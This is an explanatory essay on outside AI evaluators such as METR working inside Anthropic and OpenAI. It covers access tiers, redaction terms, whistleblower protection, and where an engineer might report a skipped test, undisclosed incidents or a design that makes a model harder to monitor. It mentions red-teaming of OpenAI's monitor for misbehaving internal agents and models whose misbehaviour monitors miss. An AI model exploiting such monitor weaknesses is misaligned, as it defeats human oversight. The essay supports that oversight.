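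Anthropic and METR announced the most generous arrangement so far on 15 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly criticise those redactions if it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

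Anthropic plans to give evaluators three tiers of access. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest.

OpenAI started with a smaller experiment. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal agents. METR's *Updates*, which dates its post about the work to 22 October, says they found several new vulnerabilities. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI redacted some of what METR could share. Some redaction was probably sensible, because a list of unfixed vulnerabilities in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to get past it. Fuller agreements followed in November, though the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed thought these fell short of what Sam Altman had promised.

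Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. The comparison is helpful partly because the two arrangements give inspectors different powers. Bank examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change, and the bank can't remove them. But most of what they find stays confidential. METR can publish much more but can't order Anthropic to do anything.

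An evaluator is therefore better suited to receive disclosures about secrecy than about an urgent wrong. If someone tells METR about a skipped test, METR may eventually report it, but a manager or regulator could order the test. METR doesn't seem to think that evaluation replaces whistleblowing. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends "much stronger whistleblower protections" to assure the public that companies follow their own policies.

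### What staff may say to an evaluator

UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is much broader than telling them to answer approved questions, since an employee can apparently mention something METR hadn't thought to ask about. An evaluator is most likely to learn of a deep secret that way.

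Whether people do this depends on who else is present. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that one idea for preventing leaks in the October negotiations was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. Observers might stop an evaluator from taking a design, but they would also stop a nervous employee from saying that the last report left something out. Companies could have the observers supervise access to sensitive systems and keep them out of interviews.

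Permission from the company also does not guarantee legal protection. Ganz and Koch warn that American states do not consistently protect *duty speech*, which is what employees say as part of their normal work. An employer could therefore argue that someone who answered METR's questions was only doing their job, not whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch want the law to cover duty speech explicitly and to protect evaluators as well as employees. Until it does, the staff who talk to evaluators most may have some of the weakest claims to legal protection.

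The company has to trust evaluators too. An evaluator that works with several rivals could accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how its staff use codenames such as "playful-panda" for unreleased models, even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Hackers have also targeted METR, which disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

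### What an evaluator may publish

An evaluator can tell the public only what its contract allows. Companies have loosened these terms quickly, at least for the evaluators they know best.

| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, including its raw chain of thought | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post |
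| Anthropic's lowest tier | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information | Redactions, which the evaluator may dispute publicly |
| Anthropic's highest tier (METR) | Close to an employee's | Much the same as the middle tier |
| OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood, October 2026 | Three weeks testing its internal monitoring | OpenAI redacted some findings |

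METR (2026) put the terms of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in a note on independence at the top of the post. Readers who see the note learn that OpenAI had to approve the evaluation and can discount it accordingly, which is far better than not knowing.

Both companies had reportedly wanted tighter control than they had publicly endorsed. Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made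 major redactions.

Editing a report can matter even if it removes no findings. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, says that OpenAI removed non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face attack and also changed its structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said their main conclusions remained. But many readers remember a report's tone longer than its conclusions, so a company that wants credit for an independent report should not change its tone.

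The public needs to know that a redaction exists and whether it hides anything important. METR has a good method for this. Anthropic gave it an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the redactions as well as the argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, states near the top that, except where noted, nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The remaining secrets are shallow, meaning that the public knows they exist, and someone who has seen them has vouched for keeping them secret.

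That person has to be free to say otherwise. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for these assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR depends on donations instead. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that offends a company may still lose the access it needs for its next report. RBC-Ukraine reports that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent evaluations, broad access, and protection for evaluators against reprisals. A legal right of access would help evaluators more than any contractual promise, because the company could not withdraw it after a bad review.

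### Where the engineer should take each fact

The engineer should take (a), the skipped test, to someone who can run it. That could be the manager responsible, then the board if the manager refuses. The engineer could reasonably go to California's attorney general next, or first if they expect retaliation or a cover-up. In Europe, the engineer could go straight to the AI Office if the AI Act required the test. The engineer should normally try these options before going to a newspaper, unless the model is about to cause serious harm and nobody with authority will answer in time.

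The best recipient for a disclosure about (b), the silence about incidents, would be an evaluator embedded in the company on the terms METR had at Anthropic, because those terms cover incidents and give the company no veto. The engineer could describe the category of incident and suggest which records to request. The evaluator could then tell the public that the company never reports such incidents, even if it had to leave out a customer's name or an unfixed weakness.

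Many companies have no such evaluator. If the law requires the company to report the incidents, a regulator can fill that role. If it doesn't, the engineer may want to go to a legislator, since the obvious remedy is a new reporting duty. But American law gives the engineer little protection for telling a legislator about a company's lawful silence. A journalist could make the issue public, but the engineer would have even less protection.

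For (c), the design that makes a model harder to monitor, the engineer should separate the effect from the method. An evaluator can measure the effect if the company lets it read the model's raw chain of thought, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR's agreement excludes model architecture, so under similar terms the engineer couldn't explain why the model had become harder to monitor. METR might discover that people now miss half of a model's misbehaviour without learning whether the next model will be worse or whether the company could easily reverse the change.

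The engineer should disclose the method to someone who can see it in confidence and act on it. If the engineer suspects that the design breaks the company's framework or another law, they should go to the attorney general, preferably after talking to a lawyer. If the design seems lawful, the board is the safest recipient with the power to change it. Its members may not understand the engineer's explanation, so the board should be willing to hire an outside expert and show them the architecture.
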